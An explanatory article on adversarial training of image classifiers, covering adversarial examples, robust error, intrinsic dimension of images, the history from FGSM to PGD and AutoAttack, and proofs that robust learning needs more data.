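# Adversarial training and how much data it needs: the argument from the intrinsic dimension of images

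## What adversarial examples, sample complexity and intrinsic dimension are

Adversarial training is a way to make an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, resist small changes chosen to make it fail. Engineers train the classifier on the worst altered version of each training picture that an attack can find. The method works only in part, and one explanation is that classifiers have too little training data. According to this argument, the number of training pictures needed grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of natural images, which is roughly the number of independent ways a picture can vary and still be a natural picture.

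### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* sets aside 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, so a photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each number is an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1.

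An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker might change each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph of a cat by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. A person would still see the same photograph, but if a classifier that labelled the original correctly now answers "truck", the altered picture is an adversarial example. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013).

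How well a classifier tolerates random noise is a poor guide to how it handles changes made on purpose to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on pictures of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on the scale from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, found by searching for whatever raised the classifier's error, reduced its accuracy to zero.

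The attacker's limit is defined using a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen norm, and all the pictures within ε of a given picture form the ε-ball around it. (In the ℓ∞ norm this "ball" is a cube.) For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark, uses ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, limits small enough that the correct label should not change.

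These two limits allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times what the ℓ2 limit allows. But the ℓ2 limit lets an attacker change a single number by half its range if the others stay the same. Both distances are short compared with the distance between two images of random pixel values. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the expected squared distance between two such images as 512, which corresponds to a distance of about 22.6.

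### Clean error, robust error and sample complexity

Write x for a picture, y for its correct class and f(x) for the class that the classifier assigns. Two error rates follow:

clean error = E [ 1{ f(x) ≠ y } ]

robust error = E [ max over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x′) ≠ y } ]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. E is the average over all the labelled pictures that the data source could supply. Robust error is therefore the average of the worst error within each picture's ε-ball, and a picture counts as a failure if any point in its ball is misclassified. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, write the same quantity as the probability that the ball contains a misclassified point. Since x lies in its own ball, robust error is never lower than clean error.

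In experiments, researchers report one minus each of these rates, measured on test images, as clean accuracy and robust accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, a network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The top entry, a network with adversarial training, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

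Those robust accuracies are upper bounds. Each of a photograph's 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, from 8 steps down to 8 steps up, so the ball around it can hold 17^3,072 pictures, about 10^3,780, which is too many to check. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Researchers instead run strong attacks, usually a standard set of four called AutoAttack, and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack can only lower the count, sometimes by a lot. One defence on the RobustBench leaderboard had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but a more persistent search reduced that to 7.40%.

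Both formulas average over every picture that the source could supply, but training uses a finite number of them. The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of training examples needed to reach a stated error with stated confidence, for instance an error of at most 5% for at least 99% of random draws of the training set. The definition includes a confidence level because a random draw can be unrepresentative and contain, say, hardly any trucks. The same collection of pictures can have a larger sample complexity for robust error than for clean error.

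"Sample complexity" can also mean either the number of examples one learning method needs or the smallest number any method could need, and this ambiguity causes trouble in this literature. If one method needs many examples, another may still need far fewer.

### Pictures as points on a sheet

An image with d pixel values is a point in a space of d dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a map. The number d is called the ambient dimension, and it is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Nearly all points in this space look like static, so choosing pixel values at random would almost never produce a recognizable picture, such as one of a cat. The support of the data is the set of pictures that the source can produce, and it occupies a tiny part of the space.

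Murase and Nayar (1995), in *Visual Learning and Recognition of 3-D Objects from Appearance*, put an object on a motorised turntable and photographed it in 90 positions, 4 degrees apart, under each of five directions of light. Each of the 450 pictures had 128 × 128 pixels, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. A small turn of the table changes the picture only a little, so neighbouring positions give neighbouring points. With the lamp fixed, the points trace a closed curve as the object makes a full turn. Moving the lamp as well extends the curve into a surface. Writing down one of these pictures takes 16,384 numbers, but two numbers, the angle of the table and the angle of the lamp, are enough to locate it on the surface.

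The sheet also includes the views between the photographs. Murase and Nayar filled these in by smooth interpolation, then took new pictures of each object in positions between the old ones. Their system found the point on the sheet nearest to each new picture and used it to recover the object's angle, with an average error of about half a degree.

Mathematicians call such a set a manifold. Up close, the area around any of its points looks like a piece of a line, a plane or a flat space of higher dimension. The intrinsic dimension, k, is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the support. For the turntable pictures, k is 2. A manifold can bend, so a set of pictures can occupy many more flat directions than its intrinsic dimension. The turntable surfaces bend a good deal, and Murase and Nayar worked with around ten flat directions to hold these two-dimensional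 surfaces.

The remaining d − k directions lead off the sheet, and their number is called the codimension. For the turntable, it is 16,382. An attacker who can change each pixel separately can use all of these directions, and the result may be a picture that no position of the table and lamp could produce. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) therefore describes a robust classifier as one that must correctly label both the sheet and everything within ε of it. This surrounding layer has d dimensions, although the sheet has only k.

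Real photographs are messier than this. Even on the turntable, a shiny or finely textured object can look abruptly different after a small turn, so the sheet is not always smooth. Photographs of cats differ in posture, fur, background, distance and many other ways that nobody has fully listed. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the idea that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold controversial, though they think the evidence favours it. Their estimates of k for CIFAR-10 range from 13 to 26, depending on how many neighbours of each picture the calculation uses. Even the highest estimate is far below 3,072.

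### Why the count grows exponentially with dimension

Suppose the turntable could also tilt the object, again in 90 steps. Photographing every combination would then take 450 × 90 = 40,500 pictures. A third axis of rotation with 90 steps would bring the total to more than 3.6 million, because each new way of varying the picture multiplies the number needed.

A line of length 1 divides into 10 pieces of length 1/10. A square of side 1 divides into 10 × 10 = 100 small squares of side 1/10, a cube into 1,000 small cubes, and a k-dimensional cube into 10^k. Covering the k-dimensional cube with balls of radius 1/20 also takes at least 10^k of them, because each ball fits inside a small cube of side 1/10 and so has no more volume than that cube.

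A δ-cover is a set of points such that every point of the support lies within distance δ of at least one of them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell construct one for a flat k-dimensional cube of side L from a regular grid. The centre of a grid cell is farthest from the grid points, at √k/2 times the grid spacing, so a spacing of 2δ/√k is small enough. The grid then has about (√k·L / 2δ)^k points. The exponent is k, and the ambient dimension d does not affect the count, so a flat sheet needs the same number of points in a space of a hundred dimensions as in a space of a million.

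At ten balls per axis, covering a 20-dimensional region takes at least 10^20 balls. Even five dimensions would take at least 100,000, twice the number of training images in CIFAR-10. The formula is also very sensitive to its inputs. Pope and colleagues' estimates for CIFAR-10 range from 13 to 26 dimensions, which raises the count from 10^13 to 10^26, a factor of ten trillion. Halving the radius of the balls multiplies the number of grid points by 2^k in k dimensions, or about a million when k is 20.

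These geometric facts have consequences for learning only under a further premise. If a function's values at the corners of a k-dimensional cube are unrelated, learning them takes 2^k measurements, one for each corner, whereas k + 1 well-chosen measurements determine the function everywhere if it is known to be linear. A covering count is therefore the amount of data a learner needs when each example carries information only about its immediate surroundings. Much of the dispute is about how far that holds for neural networks and photographs.

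### Three claims about data

A modest claim in this field is that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple artificial source of data and every learning algorithm. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, but caution that most of the formal results rest on artificial data much simpler than real images.

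The claim that robust learning needs exponentially more data as the intrinsic dimension rises is far stronger than the modest claim and does not follow from it. In the example of Schmidt and colleagues, the extra factor grows roughly as the square root of d, which for d = 3,072 is about 55 before constants, a burdensome but feasible increase. To show that robustness is responsible for an exponential increase, one must show that the ratio between the number of examples needed for robust learning and for ordinary learning grows exponentially with k. Showing that robust learning takes exponentially many examples is not enough, because ordinary learning may take exponentially many too. Pope and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Narayanan and Niyogi in which this is true of ordinary learning of a boundary between two classes.

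Another claim is that adversarial training in particular uses data inefficiently. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare an idealised form of it, which guarantees correct labels only inside balls around the training images, with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the closest training image. They construct a case in which the idealised method needs exponentially more examples to reach the same robustness. If real adversarial training behaves this way, a better method could achieve more with the same images. A limit on every algorithm could be overcome only with more data or additional knowledge about the problem. Low robust accuracy after adversarial training on 50,000 images would be expected under any of these claims, so it can't be used to decide between them.

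## How training on attacked images became the standard defence, 2013 to 2018

Adversarial training dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" and tried training on such images. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grid of 784 grey pixels. To make an adversarial example, they picked a wrong label and ran a general-purpose optimisation routine to search for the smallest change to the image that made the network give that label. They mixed a pool of these examples into the ordinary training set and kept replacing part of the pool with new ones. A small network trained on this mixture misread less than 1.2% of the test digits, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained without the pool.

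Both figures are error rates on clean images. Szegedy and colleagues used attacked images to try to improve ordinary accuracy, and saw a gain only when they also attacked the signals passing between the network's layers. Their search was also too slow to repeat throughout the training of a large network.

### The one-step attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the attack cheap. A network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce a loss, which measures how badly it does on the correct label. The calculation that shows how the loss depends on each weight can also show how it depends on each pixel. This list of slopes is the gradient. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the slopes, and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

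x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y) )

Here θ stands for all the weights, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to work because they thought neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the attack shifts its score by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

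For example, a classifier with two inputs might compute the score 2x₁ − x₂ and predict class +1 when the score is positive and class −1 when it is negative. A training example x = (0.3, 0.5) from class +1 has a score of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the classifier is narrowly right. With ε = 0.1, the attack lowers the first input, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. This gives x′ = (0.2, 0.6), with a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier is now wrong. No other point in the ball has a lower score, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere.

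Adversarial training updates the weights on x′ and keeps the label +1. Under the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·score)), one update with a learning rate of 1 adds y·x′ / (1 + e^(y·score)) to the weights. Here 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) is 0.55, so the weights move from (2, −1) to (2.11, −0.67). The original point now scores 0.30 and the attacked point 0.02, so the classifier labels the whole ball correctly. An ordinary update on x would have moved the weights to (2.14, −0.76). The original point would then score 0.26 and the attacked point −0.03, so the attack would still succeed.

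On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked images, weighted equally, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Its error on digits attacked in one step was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without such training. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or higher. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, so random noise rarely produces a hard training example.

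### Why one step was not enough

The next test was on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used 50 machines to train a network on one-step attacks. Against one-step attacks of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, close to the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs. When they instead attacked it in about ten steps of one level each, recomputing the gradient every time, accuracy fell to 3.0%, barely better than the 1.8% of a network with ordinary training.

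Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that some networks classified attacked pictures more accurately than clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. An attacker who uses the true label to compute a single step changes the picture in a simple, predictable way, and the network can learn to infer the label from the change. This can't fully explain the failure, though, because they trained their main ImageNet network on a variant of the attack that did not use the true label. They also tried training on multi-step attacks, found no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

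### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, got multi-step training to work on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They began by writing down what a robust network should achieve:

minimise over θ: E [ max over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x′, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the picture in the ball with the highest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep that loss low. The expression has the same form as robust error, but it uses a smooth loss instead of a count of mistakes because a count has no useful slope for training to follow.

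A low value of the min-max objective guarantees robustness. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the network misclassifies a picture, some other class has at least as high a probability, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Robust error is therefore at most the objective divided by ln 2. This is the main argument in principle for adversarial training, because the objective bounds the error the defender cares about, while many rival defences were designed around some side effect of known attacks.

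Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the one-step attack in small steps and returns to the ball whenever it leaves:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓ loss(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) ) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which for the ℓ∞ norm simply clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value. (The method climbs the loss, but one can equally describe it as descending the negative of the loss, hence the name.) On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps, all in brightness levels out of 255. One round of training goes as follows:

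1. Take a batch of training photographs with their labels.
2. Shift every pixel value by a random amount between −8 and +8 levels.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, move each value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to within 8 levels of the original. Do this seven times.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting pictures, using the original labels.

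The trainer then moves on to the next batch. By the time the trainer returns to the same photographs, the network has changed, so the trainer creates new attacks on them.

Step 4 treats the attacked picture as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which picture is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because at an exact worst case the slope of the loss with respect to the weights gives a direction that also lowers the maximum loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, since they are not perfectly smooth and PGD does not find exact maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the attacked loss fell steadily during training.

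They also checked whether PGD was missing images with much higher loss. For each of several images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist any attack based on gradients.

The table gives their results for one network design on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Each figure is the percentage of test photographs that the network classified correctly.

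| Training | Unaltered | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| On one-step attacks | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD attacks | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The middle row shows label leaking most clearly, with accuracy of 95.1% on attacked photographs, higher than the 90.3% on clean ones, but 0% against PGD. Training on PGD lowered clean accuracy somewhat but was the only one of the three methods that resisted a multi-step attack.

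### What it costs

Ordinary training computes one gradient for each batch. Seven-step adversarial training computes seven for the attack and one for the weights, so it takes about eight times as much work. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues took about 80 hours to train. ImageNet needed far more hardware, and *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports the first PGD training at that scale, on 53 machines.

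Much of this computing time turned out to be unnecessary. Wong and colleagues returned to one-step training but started each attack from a random point in the ball. At ε = 8/255, this raised robust accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack from 0% to 44%. A slightly longer step raised it to 46%, about what Mądry and colleagues had achieved. With further standard speed-ups, Wong and colleagues could train a network with 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. A lack of computing time was not what kept robust accuracy near that level. Doubling the original step length brought robust accuracy back to 0%, but the results still showed that one-step training had failed earlier partly because attacks always started at the unaltered image.

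### The broken defences of 2018

By 2018 adversarial training had many rivals, and several had better reported results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that the International Conference on Learning Representations had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that are useless to an attacker even though the adversarial examples remain. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits on attackers specified for each defence.

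One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for a brighter pixel. The row changes in jumps, so it has no gradient for an attacker to follow. The defence's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, left the network otherwise unchanged, and reduced the accuracy to 0%. The reported accuracy with adversarial training added was 80%, which fell to 30% under their attack. This was below the 47% of adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against an attack that was too weak.

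Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The only other defence whose claim held up was a variant of adversarial training with a much weaker claim, 15% accuracy under attack at about half the perturbation size. These results did a lot to make adversarial training the standard defence, but they do not prove that it is robust. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to rule out every possible attack, because a single successful one is enough to defeat a defence.

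### A common test

Researchers still tested their own defences with attacks and settings they chose themselves, which made the published numbers hard to compare. To fix this, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Its four attacks run with the same settings on every network.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One of these also uses a different loss. With the usual loss, the gradient can be so small when a network is extremely confident that a computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in. Multiplying a network's outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing its decisions. The new loss is a ratio of differences between outputs, so the constant cancels. The third attack looks for the nearest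 misclassified image. The fourth searches at random without using gradients, so it can expose defences that only hide the gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the network's original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is decent support for their conjecture about PGD. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison all used some form of adversarial training. The most robust MNIST network had been trained so that its robustness could be proved mathematically, and the proof guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack later became the basis of the RobustBench leaderboard, which *VanillaBench* (2026)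 describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

### Naming the attack in advance

The min-max objective requires specifying in advance which changes the attacker may make. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that real attackers seldom keep to such limits. Their example is someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the video, add a border or film a television screen, because viewers only need to be able to follow the fight. None of these changes fits in a small ℓ∞ ball. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that most papers on defences had studied "toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern.

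Adversarial training tends to protect a network mainly against attacks similar to those used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training on ℓ∞ attacks gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Even against ℓ∞ attacks, the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 lost accuracy sharply when the changes went slightly beyond that limit.

The usual argument for the ε-ball, which limits an attacker to changes of at most size ε, is that a claim of robustness must specify what the network is robust to. Athalye and colleagues ask for claims that name the norm, the perturbation size and the attacker's access to the network, so that others can test them. They could refute the defences of 2018 on their own terms only because the designers had stated such limits. This argument supports using the ε-ball to measure robustness, but it gives less reason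 to think that the measurement predicts security, and Athalye and colleagues themselves say that the assumed attacker should be realistic. A network that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who can make both tiny and larger changes, but success against tiny changes is weak evidence of safety against that attacker.

The method also assumes that every picture in the ball has the same correct label as the original, since nobody labels the attacked pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the procedure to a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points". The assumption is reasonable for ordinary photographs at 8 levels out of 255, but it fails for large enough balls. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Training would then teach the network to give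 the same grey square every label. Experimenters therefore keep ε well below the point where labels change, which they judge by eye.

### Near-perfect in training, under half in testing

The 2017 results did not explain where the remaining errors came from. The network might have been too small, or PGD training too weak, to fit the attacked images at all. To investigate, Schmidt and colleagues repeated the PGD training on CIFAR-10 in 2018 and tracked accuracy on both the training and test images.

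The network fitted the training set fully, even under attack. On test photographs under the same kind of attack, its accuracy was 47%, then the best published figure for CIFAR-10. This was about 50 percentage points below its robust accuracy in training, a difference known as the robust generalization gap. Clean accuracy on the test photographs was about 87%, so it was mainly the network's resistance to attack that failed to generalize. On MNIST, the gap was small and robust accuracy on test digits was around 90%.

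The network was large enough to classify 50,000 photographs correctly under PGD attack, and training found weights that did this, which rules out the simplest explanations for its errors on new photographs. Its answers were robust around the photographs it had seen but not around most new ones, which is the usual sign of too little data. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly.

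## The first proof that robust learning needs more data, 2018

A robust accuracy of 47% on test photographs might mean that CIFAR-10 is too small, or only that PGD training makes poor use of it. Schmidt and colleagues looked for a learning problem in which no training method could produce a robust model without extra data. Nobody knows the probability distribution of photographs, so they used artificial data whose distribution they could write down exactly.

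### Two Gaussian classes

The data has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. The centre of class +1 is a list of d numbers, θ, and the centre of class −1 is −θ. An example is the centre of its class plus random noise:

x = y·θ + σ·g

Here y is the label, g is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve), and σ sets the noise level. θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The learner has to infer θ from labelled examples.

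At high noise levels, each coordinate is very weak evidence of the class. If the coordinates of θ are all +1 or −1 and σ = 4.8, the sign of a single coordinate indicates the correct class only 58% of the time. But there are d coordinates, and their errors are independent.

The simplest learner multiplies one labelled example by its label and uses the result as weights, w = y·x. It classifies a new example x′ by the sign of the weighted sum w·x′. The two copies of θ, one in w and one in x′, contribute θ·θ = d to this sum, with the correct sign. Multiplying the noise in the two examples adds d random terms, which mostly cancel and leave a total of about σ²√d. The θ term is larger as long as σ is below some constant times d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues proved that at such noise levels one example is enough, with high probability, for a clean error of at most 1%.

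For d = 3,072, the proof covers noise levels up to σ = 0.69. This limit is cautious, since calculating the error directly gives about 4.8.

### Why the attacker gains more than the noise

An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε can lower a weighted sum by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as with the one-step attack of 2014.

With one training example and σ = 4.8, the weights are mostly noise. On an unaltered example this does little harm, because the errors in different weights mostly cancel. But an attacker can lower the score by ε·|wᵢ| at every coordinate i, even where wᵢ is only noise, and these reductions add up. The average absolute weight is about 3.9, so an attacker with ε = 1/4 can lower the score by about 0.98d, which removes almost all of the useful part. The classifier has a clean error of about 1% and a robust error of about 48%.

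Averaging y·x over n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, so the attacker's total gain falls roughly as ε·σ·d/√n until the true weights dominate. To keep that gain well below d, n must be proportional to ε²σ². σ² is proportional to √d at the highest noise level that still allows ordinary learning from one example, so n has to grow as ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues used this reasoning to prove an upper bound. For ε up to 1/4, averaging a constant multiple of ε²√d examples gives a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. Against very weak attacks, with ε below d^(−1/4)/4, a single example is also enough for robustness.

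### Why no other method does better

The upper bound shows how many examples are enough for averaging, but a better method might need fewer. To rule this out, the proof draws the coordinates of θ at random from the standard normal distribution and works out what any learner could know after n examples.

1. The learner's best estimate of θ is a list m, which is the average of the examples (each multiplied by its label) shrunk towards zero. Its coordinates have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is much less than σ².
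2. Given everything the learner has seen, a new example of class +1 comes from a round Gaussian cloud centred on m, and a new example of class −1 comes from an identical cloud centred on −m.
3. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every example of class +1 and add m to every example of class −1. Both clouds are then centred on zero.
4. The attacked examples of the two classes now have the same distribution, so every classifier gets half of them wrong on average.

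The largest of d normal coordinates is about √(2 log d) times the typical size, so the attack works whenever n is below a constant times ε²σ²/log d. With σ at a constant multiple of d^(1/4), the two results together are:

c·ε²√d / log d ≤ examples needed for robustness ≤ c′·ε²√d

The constants c and c′ do not depend on d. The lower bound holds for neural networks as well as weighted sums, even with unlimited computing power. No proof of this kind could establish an error above one half, because a classifier that always answers +1 classifies half the examples correctly under any attack.

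The attacker in this proof uses one fixed shift for each class and can compute it from the training data without seeing the classifier. The same shifts therefore defeat every classifier trained on that data. Researchers had already noticed that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another, and Schmidt and colleagues point out that this happens even in their simple model.

### The bound at the size of a CIFAR-10 image

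For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, but the constants do not support the conclusion that a robust classifier needs 55 times as much data.

The upper bound is 64·ε²√d examples for noise levels up to d^(1/4)/32, using the constants in Schmidt and colleagues' appendix. At ε = 1/4, this is 222 examples at a noise level of at most 0.23. But a more exact inequality from the same proof shows that one example is enough for robustness up to ε = 0.33 at this image size and noise level, so there is no gap.

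The lower bound is ε²σ²/(8 log d). Even at the much higher noise level of 4.8, it comes to about 0.02 examples, which is too low to rule out any training set size. For ε = 1/4, it reaches one example only when d is about 26 million, the number of values in a colour photograph of nearly nine megapixels.

For d = 3,072, σ = 4.8 and ε = 1/4, a direct calculation shows that averaging five examples brings the robust error below 1%, while one example is enough for a clean error of 1%. This method therefore needs about five times as many examples for robustness, and the lower bound doesn't prove that other methods need even that many. The theorem does establish that, once d is large, a hundredfold increase in d raises the number of examples needed about tenfold, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

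Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why the bound might not apply to real images. Real images may have much less noise than the model assumes. The lower bound is also an average over all possible centres θ, whereas a practical method has to work only for the classes that exist. A method with some built-in knowledge of images could need fewer examples, and convolutional networks already have a little, because they detect the same local patterns everywhere in a picture. The model also treats the noise in each coordinate as independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values.

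This gap is polynomial in the ambient dimension d, not exponential. It doesn't depend on the data having a low intrinsic dimension k, because Gaussian noise spreads the data in all d directions, which makes k equal to d. The exponential claim comes from a separate argument about covering a low-dimensional sheet.

### A model in which the extra cost disappears

The high robust accuracy on MNIST seems hard to reconcile with a general shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels explained the high accuracy, and they built a second model to test the idea.

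In this Bernoulli model, every coordinate of an example is either +1 or −1. The two classes have fixed, exactly opposite patterns of these values, and each coordinate of an example independently matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. A small τ makes each coordinate less informative about the class, as a large σ does in the Gaussian model. One training example is again enough for a clean error of 1% if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). For an MNIST digit, with d = 784, the proof requires each pixel to match about 73% of the time.

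Linear classifiers again need more data to be robust. With τ at that level and an attack of comparable size, they need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. If ε is above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it is trained on.

The learner can avoid needing extra data by rounding each coordinate before classifying, to +1 if it is zero or more and to −1 otherwise. An attacker with ε below 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate that started as +1 or −1, so rounding restores the original example exactly. The robust error then equals the clean error, and one example is enough for both.

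The Gaussian and Bernoulli models are about equally easy to learn without an attacker, but only the Gaussian model requires every learner to use more examples for robustness. The number of extra examples therefore depends on the data. In the Bernoulli model it also depends on the type of classifier, since linear classifiers need more examples and those with rounding do not. Rounding doesn't remove the need for more examples in the Gaussian model, because its coordinates vary continuously and the lower bound covers every possible classifier.

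### Experiments on three image collections

Schmidt and colleagues then measured how accuracy rises with the number of training images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 colour photographs of digits from house numbers. They trained networks on nested subsets of each dataset, starting at about a thousand images, with equal numbers from each class. They attacked the test images with 20 steps of PGD at several perturbation sizes. The largest were 0.3 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, and 4 levels out of 255 on SVHN. For each subset and attack size, they kept the best result from networks trained at different perturbation sizes.

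On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. SVHN is the most informative because it is large enough to show where the curves flatten out. Clean accuracy reached its maximum there with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8 levels was still below 50% even with all the training images.

They also tested the prediction about rounding by replacing the first layer of some MNIST networks with two fixed filters. One filter outputs the amount by which a pixel exceeds a threshold, so a black pixel an attacker has brightened slightly still gives zero. The other does the same for pixels that are slightly darker than white. These networks became robust with significantly fewer training images, and at ε = 0.1 the filters brought robust accuracy close to the best then known with no other change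 to the network or its training. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference.

The MNIST result is good evidence for the explanation, because the theory predicted both the success there and the failure on CIFAR-10. The curves for different training-set sizes are weaker evidence for a limit on all methods, because the robust networks in those experiments were trained with PGD. The curves show how much data that method needs on real images, and a different method might need less. On MNIST, for example, changing the first layer greatly reduced the number of images needed.

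### Sharper results for Gaussian classes

The original analysis covered only round Gaussian clouds, ℓ∞ attacks and low noise. For a more general version of the problem, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the exact lowest error any learning rule can achieve with each number of examples. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) extends the analysis to clouds of any shape and attacks measured in any norm.

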